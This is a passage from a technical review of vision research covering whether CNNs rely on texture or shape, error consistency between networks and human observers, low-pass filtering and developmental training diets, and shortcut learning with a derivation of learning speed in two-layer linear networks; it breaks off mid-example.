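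The score also depends on which answers are allowed. A CNN trained on ImageNet chooses among 1,000 labels, but the test considers only 16 categories. Kim and colleagues found that when all the labels were allowed, CNNs gave the correct shape label for 4% of the images and the correct texture label for 21%. With only the 16 categories, the figures were 20% and 30%. Many of the "shape decisions" in the usual score are thus answers that the network would not have given with all its labels available.

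To separate skill from preference, Kim and colleagues built a benchmark called REFINED-BIAS, which shows one cue at a time. Its shape images are white contours on black, and its texture images consist of rearranged patches from inside the object. For each cue they calculate

sensitivity = (1/N) Σ 1/rᵢ

where N is the number of images and rᵢ is the position of the correct label in the model's ranking for image i. A correct label in first place adds 1, one in second place adds 0.5 and one in hundredth place adds 0.01. A standard ResNet-50 scores 0.563 for shape and 0.568 for texture, which is practically a tie.

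The tie depends on the benchmark's choice of categories, ten with distinctive shapes, such as hourglass, and ten with distinctive textures, such as strawberry. Different categories could favor either cue. White contours on black are also unfamiliar, a problem that cue-conflict images were meant to avoid, although CNNs still named 46% of these shapes correctly on average. Because each image contains a single cue, the benchmark measures how well a network can use that cue, not which cue it would follow if the two conflicted.

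Its sensitivity scores are still useful for checking the ratio. In adversarial training, researchers train a network on images altered slightly to make it fail. Kim and colleagues found that a strong version raised the cue-conflict shape bias of a ResNet-50 from 22% to 74%. But sensitivity to shape fell from 0.563 to 0.429, and sensitivity to texture fell from 0.568 to 0.503. A developer who looked only at shape bias would conclude that the network had become much better at using shape.

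Geirhos and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, which they called Shape-ResNet, on stylised and ordinary images together and then on ordinary images alone. It reached 76.7% accuracy on ImageNet, slightly higher than the standard network. But in tests by Kim and colleagues, its shape bias was only 22.9%, almost the same as the standard network's 22.2%, so a stronger preference for shape can't explain its higher accuracy.

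### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, distinguish a network's preference for a cue from its reliance on it. Preference is about which cue decides the answer when two cues point to different labels, while reliance is how much accuracy on ordinary images depends on a cue being there. A cue-conflict test measures preference, so even a perfect one would not measure how much a network needs texture in ordinary photographs.

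A network can prefer texture to shape in every conflict without relying on texture at all. For example, a network might give each category 2 points if its texture is present and 1 point if its shape is present, then pick the category with the most points. For a cat with elephant skin, "elephant" gets 2 points and "cat" gets 1. The network follows texture in every such conflict, so its shape bias is 0. But without texture, an ordinary cat still gets 1 point for "cat" and none for any other category, so removing texture does not reduce accuracy.

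Burgert and colleagues also object to the cue-conflict images and to the response screen. The transferred textures include colour and pieces of contour. They fill the background as well as the object, so the images give a CNN more texture than shape to pick up. The icons on the response screen showed people the outlines of the categories, which could have biased them towards shape.

Their own test uses 800 ordinary ImageNet photographs from the same kind of 16 categories and suppresses one kind of information at a time. A bilateral filter, which smooths fine detail but keeps strong edges, reduces texture. Conversion to grey removes colour. To disrupt shape, the researchers cut the image into a grid and shuffle the pieces. A 3 by 3 grid has pieces about 75 pixels wide and mainly destroys global shape, while a 6 by 6 grid has pieces about 37 pixels wide and also breaks up local shape. Twenty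 people took part, choosing from written category names instead of icons. The results are shares of each observer's accuracy on the unaltered photographs:

| Observer | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
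| ViT | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| ViT trained as CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when much of the texture was removed, but only 28% when local shape was removed. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs are not inherently biased towards texture but depend heavily on local shape, and that better training can reduce this dependence. The CLIP model's results were closest to people's, but it differs from the other models in both its data and its objective, so we cannot tell from this comparison which is responsible.

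Shuffling also creates false edges where the pieces meet. As a control, the researchers drew the same edges onto photographs without moving any pieces. On an 8 by 8 grid, the standard ResNet-50 scored 0.54 with the edges alone and 0.07 with shuffling. The false edges lower the score a lot, but shuffling lowers it much more. On a 4 by 4 grid, the scores were 0.81 and 0.55.

The dependence on local shape varied with the kind of image a network was trained on. When Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on other kinds of image, networks trained on medical pictures generally depended more on colour, and those trained on aerial and satellite pictures more on texture. The dependence on texture makes sense because fields and residential areas have characteristic surfaces but no fixed outline.

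A more serious problem is that the treatments differ in strength. By Burgert and colleagues' measures, typical bilateral filter settings left about 52% of the texture, whereas shuffling on a 6 by 6 grid left about 18% of the shape. These percentages come from different measures, so they are not strictly comparable. But if one treatment is much more severe than the other, it will probably reduce accuracy more, whatever the network relies on.

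### Equating the damage

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to correct for this. They point out that a loss of accuracy depends both on how much the network needs a cue and on how much information about the category the treatment destroys. Their Semantic Degradation Index (SDI) estimates the destroyed information without using the network under test. It works as follows:

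1. A fixed procedure describes each image by the strength of its patterns at several scales, measured in 21 regions that cover the image at three levels of detail. Nothing in this step is learned.
2. Using only the unaltered images, a statistical method finds the projection of these descriptions in which the 16 categories lie furthest apart.
3. In this projection, the separability J is the spread between categories divided by the spread within them.
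4. The same projection gives a new value of J for the altered images.

If zᵢ is the projected description of image i, μₖ the mean of category k, nₖ the number of its images and μ the mean of all images, then

J = Σₖ nₖ‖μₖ − μ‖² / Σₖ Σᵢ∈ₖ ‖zᵢ − μₖ‖²

SDI = 1 − J_altered / J_clean

A tiny constant in the denominator of J prevents division by zero. If blurring lowers J from 4 to 1, for example, the SDI for blurring is 0.75. An SDI of 0 means the categories are as easy to separate as before.

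Jiang and colleagues reduced texture with Gaussian blur and disrupted shape with grid distortion, which warps the image. They varied the strength of both and compared them at strengths with similar SDI. All five CNNs tested lost more accuracy under blur than under distortion. They took this as support for the view that CNNs rely more on texture than on shape, the opposite of what Burgert and colleagues had concluded.

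However, both treatments changed along with the calibration, and the paper's pilot results help to separate these influences. At one representative setting of each treatment, without matching the SDI, ResNet-50 kept 64.1% of its accuracy under blur and 72.3% under distortion. Four of the five CNNs kept more accuracy under distortion than under blur, so for them the new treatments were enough to reverse the earlier result. EfficientNet kept 75.5% under blur and 72.7% under distortion, and showed the same order as the others only when the SDI was matched.

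Of the two new treatments, grid distortion probably matters more. The accuracy that ResNet-50 kept without texture was 64%, compared with 80% in the study by Burgert and colleagues, but the accuracy it kept without shape was 72%, compared with 28%. Burgert and colleagues had also tried Gaussian blur, along with rotating patches instead of shuffling them, and found broadly the same pattern as in their main tests. Shuffling cuts every contour that crosses a patch boundary and mixes the object with its background. Distortion bends the contours but leaves them connected, so a cat's ears stay attached to its head. Jiang and colleagues chose distortion to avoid the side effects of shuffling, but it may also preserve much of the local shape that a CNN uses. The networks may differ as well, since modern training alone raised the accuracy kept under disrupted local shape from 28% to 62% in the earlier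 study.

Placing patch shuffling on the SDI scale would directly test whether calibration could explain the disagreement. It could if CNNs kept more accuracy under shuffling than under equally damaging blur. If they kept less, the two ways of disrupting shape would be measuring different things.

The SDI may also be an unfair scale for comparing distortion with blur. Its features are tied to fixed regions of the image. Bending an image moves patterns from one region to another, which can raise the SDI even if it barely affects a CNN, whose filters work at every position. A distortion and a blur with the same SDI would then not be equally harmful, and the comparison would exaggerate the reliance on texture. The SDI could also be too low for blur if its features give too little weight to the information that blur removes.

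J_clean may also be too high, because the projection can use up to 512 dimensions to separate only 800 images, and J_clean is calculated from those same images. With so many dimensions, the projection can pick up differences between categories that exist only by chance in the sample. Part of the fall in J would then reflect the loss of these chance differences, which no network needs. Jiang and colleagues report broadly consistent trends with other measures of separation, but say that their conclusion still depends on the feature space, the treatments, the models and the dataset.

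Human accuracy is another possible scale. In the tests by Burgert and colleagues, people kept 98% of their accuracy when texture was reduced and 76% when local shape was disrupted, so shuffling was clearly the harsher treatment for them, as Jiang and colleagues would expect. Dividing the standard ResNet-50's figures by the human ones gives 0.81 for texture and 0.36 for local shape, so the network still looks far more dependent on local shape than on texture. This scale isn't neutral either, because people rely on some cues more than others.

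### Recognising an object from its arrangement

Neither way of disrupting shape shows whether a network can recognise an object by how its parts fit together. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) tests this with pairs of pictures made from the same 16 square pieces. The pieces might form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other. A diffusion model makes each pair by removing noise from one image under two descriptions at once. At every step, it predicts the noise for a wolf in the first arrangement and for an elephant in the second, rearranges the second prediction to match the first arrangement, and combines the two.

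The Configural Shape Score is the share of pairs in which a model names both pictures correctly. With nine categories, guessing gives (1/9)², or about 1.2%. Suppressing texture cannot raise this score by itself, because the two pictures in each pair contain the same pieces.

Among the 86 trained models in the study, a standard ResNet-50 scored 16.7% and a ViT trained on labels scored 23.6%. SigLIP, which like CLIP is trained on images and captions, scored 77.8% with a ViT of the same size. Its ImageNet accuracy was slightly lower than the labelled ViT's (75.0% against 76.4%), so accuracy on ordinary images is a poor guide to this ability. The published scores are consistent with a test of 72 pairs. If that is the number, the ResNet-50 solved 12 pairs, the labelled ViT 17 and SigLIP 56. The difference between the first two could easily be chance, but SigLIP's lead is too large for that.

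A network is unlikely to solve the puzzle by using only the places where two pieces meet, because the BagNets, which use only small patches, scored between 1.4% and 5.5%. Doshi and colleagues also intervened in DINOv2, a self-supervised ViT that scored 61.1%. Its score dropped sharply when they let each token in a middle layer draw information only from tokens one or two patches away, but hardly changed when they allowed only more distant tokens. This is good evidence that the model recognises the anagrams by combining distant parts of the image.

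The differences between models are harder to explain. SigLIP and DINOv2 learned from much larger and more varied image collections than ImageNet. The anagrams look like paintings on a grey background, so a ResNet-50 trained on photographs might fail partly because the style is unfamiliar. But its internal features suggest that it also has trouble with how the pieces are arranged. Even in the last layer, two pictures made of the same pieces had more similar embeddings than two pictures of the same animal made of different pieces.

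The anagram results also change the interpretation of stylised training. Both stylised and adversarial training greatly raised the shape bias but raised the Configural Shape Score little or not at all. Across all models, the correlation between the two scores was 0.64, so each accounts for about 41% of the variation in the other.

This can be reconciled with the BagNet check, in which small patches were not enough to classify stylised images, if CNNs mostly use structures of intermediate size. A BagNet can use patches up to 33 pixels wide, while the pieces of an anagram are 64 pixels wide. The standard ResNet-50 in the suppression tests also performed fairly well when the pieces were 75 pixels wide and badly when they were 37. An ear or a wheel can fit into a piece of the larger size. A network that recognises such parts would use shape in one sense without being sensitive to how the parts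 are arranged.

### Which claims about texture survive

Standard CNNs trained on ImageNet prefer texture to shape. When the two conflict, these networks usually give the texture label, whereas people usually do not. The exact percentages should carry little weight, since they depend on how recognisable the cues are and which labels count. The stronger claim that CNNs are inherently biased towards texture does not hold, because changing only the training images or their augmentation switched the same ResNet-50 architecture from mostly texture answers to mostly shape answers.

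Whether CNNs rely mainly on texture remains unsettled. ResNet-50 lost between a fifth and just over a third of its accuracy when texture was reduced, so it relies on texture to some extent, and more than people do. Whether it relies even more on shape depends on whether shape is disrupted by cutting contours apart or by bending them. Until somebody tests both treatments on the same networks and a common scale, claims that CNNs are or are not biased towards texture are too broad as statements about reliance.

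A texture-biased CNN can still contain shape information, since linear probes can read the shape from its features. Standard CNNs trained to prefer shape remain poor at recognising whole objects by the arrangement of their parts, so a high shape bias does not mean that a network recognises objects this way. The models that are good at it differ from standard CNNs in architecture, objective and data at once.

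## Making the same mistakes as people

A network can match people's accuracy, and even their preference for shape, while failing on quite different images. If people have trouble with a bear's silhouette and the network has trouble with a bottle's, the two probably recognise objects differently. Researchers therefore also compare errors image by image. In one prominent comparison, networks trained to generate images seemed more like people, but this result depended largely on how sharp the test images were.

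### Error consistency

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced the standard measure, called error consistency. Two observers, human or machine, classify the same images, and each answer counts only as right or wrong. The observed agreement is the share of images that both get right or both get wrong. Two accurate observers agree on most images even if their errors are unrelated, so the measure corrects for chance. If their accuracies are p and q and they err independently, then

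expected agreement = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

Error consistency is Cohen's kappa, a statistic that social scientists use to compare raters:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A κ of 1 means both observers get exactly the same images wrong, and a κ of 0 means they agree no more often than expected by chance.

Suppose a person and a model each label 80 of 100 images correctly and agree on 78. They are then both right on 69 images and both wrong on 9, whereas chance would give about 4 shared errors. The agreement expected by chance is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, so κ = (0.78 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or about 0.31.

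Now suppose the model gets 95 images right. The expected agreement rises to 0.77. The observed agreement is highest if the person also fails on all five images that the model gets wrong. They then agree on 85 images, and κ = (0.85 − 0.77)/(1 − 0.77), or about 0.35. No model with this accuracy can score higher with this person. If the person fails on only four of the five, κ drops to 0.26. That is lower than the first model's 0.31, even though the person shared fewer than half of the first model's errors. A model that makes no errors scores 0. A ranking by κ can therefore place a more accurate model below a less accurate one simply because it makes fewer mistakes.

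In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) give κ a more concrete meaning. They imagine a model that copies a person's result, right or wrong, on some share of the images and answers independently on the rest. If the two are equally accurate, κ equals the share copied, which would be 31% in the first example. If their accuracies differ, κ is the share copied multiplied by a factor that depends on both accuracies. This factor is 1 when the person gets exactly half the images right, so Klein and colleagues recommend choosing images of that difficulty. This makes κ easier to interpret but does not remove the ceiling. If the person gets half the images right, a model with 95% accuracy can copy at most a tenth of the person's results, because copying more would push its error rate above 5%, so its κ cannot exceed 0.10.

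Even a κ of 1 would not prove that a network recognises objects the way people do. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann point out that two sorting algorithms can work differently and still always return the same list. They regard similar errors as necessary but not sufficient for a similar strategy. κ also ignores which wrong answer an observer gives. *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems* (2024) gives the example of one system that classifies bears as cats and another that classifies them as books. The two could have the same κ with a person, although mistaking a bear for a cat is much easier to understand. The paper proposes two additional measures that compare how systems err, one for individual images and one for whole classes.

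### Comparing networks with people

In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues found that CNNs made much the same errors as one another but not as people. On images that combine one object's shape with another's texture, κ averaged 0.33 between people but only 0.07 between people and a ResNet-50. AlexNet, from 2012, scored 0.08 with people. CORnet-S, a network designed to resemble the primate visual system, scored 0.07 with people and 0.71 with the ResNet-50.

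A year later, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) made a larger comparison in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* and released a benchmark called model-vs-human. It has 17 sets of altered images, including sketches, silhouettes, and photographs with noise or low contrast. Ninety people gave 85,120 answers in a laboratory, choosing among 16 categories. Each image appeared for 200 milliseconds and was followed by a noise pattern, which limits further processing in the brain and makes the comparison with networks fairer. The benchmark scores a model by calculating κ between the model and each person at each strength of alteration, then averaging over people, strengths and finally image sets.

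Of the 52 models tested, the best matched or exceeded human accuracy on most of the sets, but all of them had a lower κ with people than people had with one another. More accurate models made more human-like errors on five sets (sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, cue-conflict images and blurred images), but not on the other twelve. The ceiling on κ may explain part of this difference, because those twelve are the sets where models were more accurate than people. CLIP came closest to people overall. Its 400 million training images are probably not enough to explain this, since Noisy Student, a network trained on 300 million, was very accurate but had a low κ. The comparison is imperfect because another model generated many of Noisy Student's labels.

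Klein and colleagues later checked how precise these scores are. They resampled the recorded answers 10,000 times, with replacement, and recalculated the benchmark each time. The gap between people and models remained, but every model's 95% confidence interval overlapped with those of its neighbours in the ranking. In a typical resample, about 6% of model pairs changed order. The ranking was even less certain on Brain-Score, which uses the same human data and ranks models by their resemblance to the brain. Any of its top ten models could have been the second best.

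The imprecision comes from having only 160 to 640 images in each condition. In simulations with a true κ of 0.5, the interval was about 0.2 wide at 400 images, which is roughly the difference between people and models. Klein and colleagues advise collecting at least 1,000 answers per observer and choosing images on which accuracy is around 75%, and no higher than 90%. Without such data, small differences in κ between two models deserve little weight.

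### Generators used as classifiers

Most models on the benchmark were trained to tell images apart. Researchers have long suspected that human vision also relies on something like a generator, an internal model of how objects produce images. *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers* (Jaini, Clark and Geirhos, 2023) tested whether image generators resemble people more closely than ordinary classifiers do.

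A diffusion model, which makes images by removing noise, can also classify them. The researchers add noise to the test image and have the model reconstruct it once for each label, using a prompt such as "A bad photo of a dog". They repeat this at many noise levels and choose the label with the smallest average error:

error(label) = average over t of w(t) · ‖x − x̂(label, t)‖²

Here x is the original image, x̂ is the reconstruction, t is the noise level from 0 to 1, and w(t) = exp(−7t) gives more weight to reconstructions from light noise. If the image shows a dog, the prompt "dog" should help the model restore it.

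Jaini and colleagues tested two diffusion models, Imagen and Stable Diffusion, as well as Parti, which generates an image piece by piece and directly gives the probability of an image under each prompt. Imagen followed shape in 99% of its shape-or-texture decisions, compared with 96% for people. Its average κ with people was 0.31, the highest reported at the time. The researchers suggested that these results came from generative training, particularly the noise in diffusion training, which might teach a model to ignore fine texture.

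They tested the idea about noise by adding diffusion-style noise to a ResNet-50's images during both training and testing. Its shape bias rose from 21% to 78%, but its κ with people fell from 0.21 to 0.18 and its accuracy from 56% to 43%. With noise only in training, its shape bias was 57% and its κ was 0.24. Noise could therefore account for much of the preference for shape, but the experiment did not reproduce Imagen's human-like errors.

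The evidence that generators make more human-like errors came from Imagen alone, since Stable Diffusion (κ = 0.26) and Parti (0.23) both scored below CLIP (0.28). Prompting also affected CLIP's shape bias, which was 57% when the researchers averaged over 80 prompts, as is usual, but 80% when they used a single prompt, as they did for the generators. Jaini and colleagues acknowledged that the models also differed in size, training data, language component and input resolution.

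### Blurring the test images

Input resolution turned out to matter. The benchmark's images are 224 pixels wide, but Imagen's base model works at 64 by 64 pixels, so Jaini and colleagues had shrunk every image before classifying it. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) asked whether the shrinking could explain the result.

Any image is a sum of striped wave patterns, each with a spatial frequency, which is its number of stripes per unit of width. Low frequencies carry large areas of light and dark, while high frequencies carry details such as fur. A low-pass filter keeps the low frequencies and weakens the high ones. Shrinking an image does this too, because a row of 224 pixels can show at most 112 cycles of light and dark, and a row of 64 pixels at most 32.

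Gaussian blur, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings, has a similar effect. It multiplies the contrast of a pattern by

exp(−2π²σ²f²)

where σ is the width of the blur in pixels and f is the frequency in cycles per pixel. With σ = 2.5 on an image 224 pixels wide, a pattern with 10 cycles across the image keeps about 78% of its contrast and one with 32 cycles keeps about 8%.

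Wolff and colleagues applied both treatments to the test images of an ordinary CLIP model without retraining it. The table compares the results with the earlier scores for generators:

| Observer | κ with people | Shape bias | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.43 | 96% | 72% |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 99% | 71% |
| Stable Diffusion | 0.26 | 93% | 69% |
| Parti | 0.23 | 92% | 58% |
| CLIP, original images | 0.28 | 60% | 78% |
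| CLIP, images shrunk to 64 pixels and enlarged again | 0.35 | 91% | 75% |
| CLIP, blurred images (σ = 2.5) | 0.37 | 96% | 72% |
| CLIP, images passed through a learned filter | 0.38 | 95% | 73% |

Blurring alone raised an ordinary CLIP model's κ with people above Imagen's and more than halved its gap from the κ between people. CLIP's κ rose across the different kinds of altered image, and blurring also raised κ for almost all the other models tested. CLIP's accuracy fell to the human level, which probably helped because it raised the maximum possible κ. This is unlikely to explain the whole gain, since the CLIP model tested by Jaini and colleagues already had 71% accuracy and a κ of only 0.28. Nor does every way of degrading the images help, since removing the low frequencies instead of the high ones drastically reduced accuracy and gave low values of κ.

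The rise in shape bias needs a more cautious interpretation because blurring removes much of the texture from the cue-conflict images, leaving the model less texture to use. Blurring doesn't change the model's weights, so its shape bias on the original images stays the same.

To find the best filter, Wolff and colleagues froze CLIP and used an algorithm to adjust 12,544 numbers that set how much of each frequency to keep. The algorithm was designed to bring CLIP's right and wrong answers closer to the pattern most consistent with the human participants. The result was a low-pass filter, although nothing in the procedure required one. The benchmark has fewer than 12,000 images, and the researchers used all of them for both fitting and testing, so the κ of 0.38 may be slightly inflated.

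### Human contrast sensitivity

Wolff and colleagues explain the benefit of blur by what people could see during the experiment. Contrast sensitivity is the reciprocal of the lowest contrast at which a person can detect a striped pattern. When people have plenty of time to look, they are most sensitive to stripes of medium fineness. When the stripes are visible for only 200 milliseconds, the sensitivity curve looks more like a low-pass filter, so people miss most fine detail. The participants were in effect classifying blurred images while the networks classified sharp ones.

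This account leads to a quantitative prediction. Wolff and colleagues took a standard model of human contrast sensitivity, based on measurements from 1979, and calculated which Gaussian blur comes closest to it at 200 milliseconds. The closest blur had a σ of about 2.5 pixels, the value that had given CLIP its highest κ. Using the human sensitivity curve itself as the filter gave a κ of 0.365, almost the same as with the best blur. This is stronger evidence than the learned filter because the curve came from experiments with striped patterns and was not adjusted to fit people's mistakes on the benchmark. It would have been stronger still if the researchers had made the prediction before they knew which blur worked best.

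A further test would be to vary the viewing time, since the best filter should change with it. This is difficult because people make fewer mistakes when they have more time, and a larger share of those mistakes come from lapses of attention or pressing the wrong key. They also move their eyes, which adds another difference from the networks.

### The highest possible score

The blurred CLIP model is close to the human average of 0.43, but that is not the maximum. Wolff and colleagues calculated the best score that any set of answers could get, using the formula for κ in a different form:

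κ = 2(r − pq) / (p + q − 2pq)

Here p is the model's accuracy, q is the person's accuracy, and r is the share of images that both get right. In the example with two accuracies of 80%, r is 0.69 and κ is again 0.31. If the model's number of correct answers is fixed, only r can change. The model then gets the highest κ by being right on the images that most people got right, with a small adjustment for differences in people's accuracy. Trying every possible number of correct answers gives the maximum for each condition, and combining the conditions gives the best κ at each overall accuracy.

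The highest possible average κ is 0.674, at an accuracy of 67%. This is higher than the agreement between people because answers that follow the majority can agree with each person better than two individuals agree with each other. As accuracy rises above 67%, the highest possible κ falls, reaching zero as accuracy approaches 100%. No model can therefore have the best possible score on both accuracy and consistency. This supports Wichmann and Geirhos's warning against ranking all models on a single scale of quality.

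### What remains of the generative hypothesis

Imagen's scores are no longer evidence that human-like errors require generative training, because an ordinary CLIP model on shrunken images had a κ of 0.35 and Imagen had 0.31. The experiment shows that low resolution is enough to produce such a score in CLIP, but not that it produced Imagen's score. To show that it did, researchers would have to train two versions of Imagen that differ only in resolution, or train the same network on the same images, once with a generative objective and once with an ordinary one.

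The shape bias of the other generators also remains unexplained. Jaini and colleagues enlarged the images to 512 pixels for Stable Diffusion and to 256 for Parti, so neither model lost fine detail through shrinking. Both still had a shape bias above 90%. The single prompt may explain part of this, given its large effect on CLIP. Stable Diffusion and Parti also convert images into compressed codes before processing them, which might remove some texture. Generative training is another possible cause, but existing comparisons cannot separate its effect from those of the prompt and compression.

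### Changing the training images

Babies see blurred, low-contrast images with little colour, and their vision takes years to mature. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, tested whether a similar start would make networks rely more on shape. They collected measurements of human vision from birth to age 25 and altered the training images to match. In the main version of this "developmental visual diet", each pass through the training set represented two months of life.

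The diet simulates the development of acuity, colour sensitivity and contrast sensitivity. For acuity, the program blurs the images less and less as training goes on. For colour sensitivity, it starts with grey images and gradually adds colour. For contrast sensitivity, it splits each image into its spatial frequencies and deletes those whose power is below a threshold. The threshold starts at around a ten-thousandth of the power of the strongest frequency and falls to zero as the simulated vision matures.

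To separate the effects, Lu and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with each of the seven possible combinations of the components. All the tests used sharp, unaltered images:

| Components of the diet | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| None (standard training) | 0.34 |
| Acuity | 0.41 |
| Acuity and colour | 0.44 |
| Contrast | 0.73 |
| Acuity, colour and contrast | 0.85 |

Contrast sensitivity alone produced a strong shape bias and about three quarters of the full diet's gain. Acuity contributed surprisingly little, given that earlier studies had concentrated on blur. Lu and colleagues argue that weak frequencies, even low ones, mostly carry texture, whereas strong ones carry an object's overall structure. Each combination was trained only once, so the smaller differences in the table could be due to chance.

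The contrast component may also work partly as a blur. In natural photographs, high frequencies are usually much weaker than low ones, so a threshold on power removes a lot of fine detail. Contrast sensitivity also matures more slowly than acuity, so the network trains on altered images for longer. The contrast treatment had more effect than the acuity treatment in this experiment, but the two may have differed in strength and duration as well as in kind. A fairer comparison would match the total amount of fine detail that each removes over training.

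The order of the images also matters. When Lu and colleagues shuffled the stages of the diet, the network received the same kinds of alteration but had a lower shape bias on average over three training runs. This suggests that early experience has a lasting effect on what the network learns.

Besides raising the shape-bias score, the diet helped networks recognise objects hidden in scenes. Lu and colleagues tested this with images in which the elements of a scene, such as the buildings of a village, are arranged to form the outline of an object. The network trained on the version of the diet with the strongest effect on shape bias named the hidden object in 36.2% of these images, compared with 8.7% for a network with standard training and 14.3% for a ResNet-50 trained on stylised images. Versions with a stronger shape bias tended to be less accurate on ordinary images, but a milder version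 still had a shape bias of 0.70 and was slightly more accurate than the standard network (65.0% against 63.0%).

Filtering the test images and changing the training images both raise shape bias, but only the change in training alters the network's weights, so only its effect persists when the network is tested on sharp images. Filtering is the better-supported explanation for errors on model-vs-human, because it corrects a known difference between what people and networks could see in that experiment. The change in training images is a better candidate for explaining how a lasting preference for shape could develop in networks, and perhaps in children.

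Lu and colleagues did not report error consistency, so it is unknown whether their networks also make more human-like mistakes. Earlier work gives some reason for doubt, since Wolff and colleagues note that networks trained on blurred images in a 2024 study had a κ only slightly higher than that of standard networks and still well below 0.2. They suggest that such training might make a network less sensitive to blur and so change its pattern of errors. Testing a standard network and a diet-trained one on both sharp and filtered images would settle the question. If the filter raised κ equally for both, the effects of training and filtering would be independent. If it raised κ less for the diet-trained network, that network would already have learned from its diet to ignore some of the detail that people cannot see in 200 milliseconds.

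## Shortcuts and the order in which features are learned

In most training sets, a network can predict the right label from several different features. It could recognise a cow by its outline, its coat or the grass around it, and the labels don't specify which it should use. When a network learns a shortcut such as grass, researchers often explain this by saying that networks are biased towards simple features. But they have used "simple" in at least five senses, and the simplest feature in one sense is not always the simplest in another.

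### What counts as a shortcut

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) sorts features by the data on which they predict the label. In its example, a network has to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right.

| Kind of feature | Works on the training images | Works on new images from the same source | Works under changed conditions | Example |
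|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformative | No | No | No | Whether the image contains a white pixel |
| Overfitting | Yes | No | No | A speck that happens to mark one training image |
| Shortcut | Yes | Yes | No | Where the object is |
| Intended | Yes | Yes | Yes | The object's shape |

A small network without convolutions learned to classify the shapes by their location. It did well on new images with the same layout but did no better than chance when stars and moons appeared in other places. An ordinary test set can expose overfitting but not a shortcut, because the shortcut still works on its images.

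The result of the table's third test depends on the conditions in which the system has to work. Grass is a shortcut if the system has to recognise cows anywhere, including unfamiliar settings such as a beach, but it is a legitimate cue if the system only counts cattle in the pastures where it was trained.

Marks on the image are usually a clearer case of a shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues describe a network that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example by a metal token visible on the scan. Pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than others, so the network could guess the diagnosis reasonably well from the hospital alone.

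Whether texture is a shortcut depends on which images a system must recognise. Geirhos and colleagues treat it as one because it misleads networks on images such as the cat with elephant skin. But elephants do have wrinkled skin, and no real photograph shows a cat with elephant skin. Texture is a shortcut for a system that must also recognise drawings or silhouettes, but much less so for one that only has to recognise photographs. Researchers also disagree about how much CNNs rely on texture.

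In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues argued that many failures of deep learning were symptoms of shortcut learning. In their account, shortcuts arise when an unintended feature of the dataset predicts the label, as grass predicts cows. Larger datasets seldom remove these correlations, because cows tend to stand on grass in them too. Training then picks up any feature that separates the labels well enough, including some too faint for people to see. They suggested that networks take shortcuts because these are easier to learn than the intended solution, and that ease of learning depends on the architecture, the data, the objective and the learning rule. Their account brought scattered failures under one description, but it gave no way to measure how easy a feature is to learn.

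### Why strong directions come first

Learning speed offers one such measure. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, calculated it for linear networks with two layers of weights. They split the task into directions, each of which links a pattern in the input to a pattern in the output. The data strength s of a direction is the strength of that link in the training data. In the network, the signal along a direction passes through a weight a in the first layer and a weight b in the second, so the network's own strength is u = ab. Training reduces the squared error (s − u)². With very small steps and a suitable unit of time, the weights change at the rates

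da/dt = b(s − u) and db/dt = a(s − u)

By the product rule, du/dt = (a² + b²)(s − u). If both weights start small and equal, a² and b² both equal u, which gives

du/dt = 2u(s − u)

The strength u grows in proportion to itself, because each weight multiplies the gradient of the other. Nothing much seems to happen at first, then u rises quickly and levels off at s. If it starts at a tiny value ε, it comes within ε of s after a time of about

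t = (1/s) ln(s/ε)

With ε = 0.001, this is 6.9 for a direction of strength 1 and 2.1 for a direction of strength 4. The stronger direction is learned 3.3 times as fast, and the ratio approaches 4 as ε shrinks.

The order comes from having two layers. A single-layer network follows du/dt = s − u, so it covers the same fraction of the distance to s in the same time, whatever s is. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) uses this difference to explain why a deep network that learns the properties of living things separates animals from plants before birds from fish. The broad distinction accounts for more of the data, so it has a larger s. Simon and colleagues list several things that strengthen the effect, including smaller starting weights, more layers and a penalty on large weights.

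### A large feature against a reliable one

The derivation assumes the inputs have been rescaled so that every feature varies by the same amount. Photographs don't meet this assumption, since a meadow can fill most of the picture while the animal's muzzle covers a small part.

Suppose a network must tell cows (label +1) from sheep (label −1) using two features. The background has the value +4 or −4 and agrees with the label in 90% of images. The muzzle has the value +1 or −1 and always agrees. Each feature has its own pair of weights, and the network adds the two results. The strength u of each path then grows at the rate 2u times the average of

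(label − output) × feature

At the start, the output is close to zero, so this average is 4 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 3.2 for the background and 1 for the muzzle. The path for the background, the less reliable feature, therefore grows 3.2 times as fast as the path for the muzzle.

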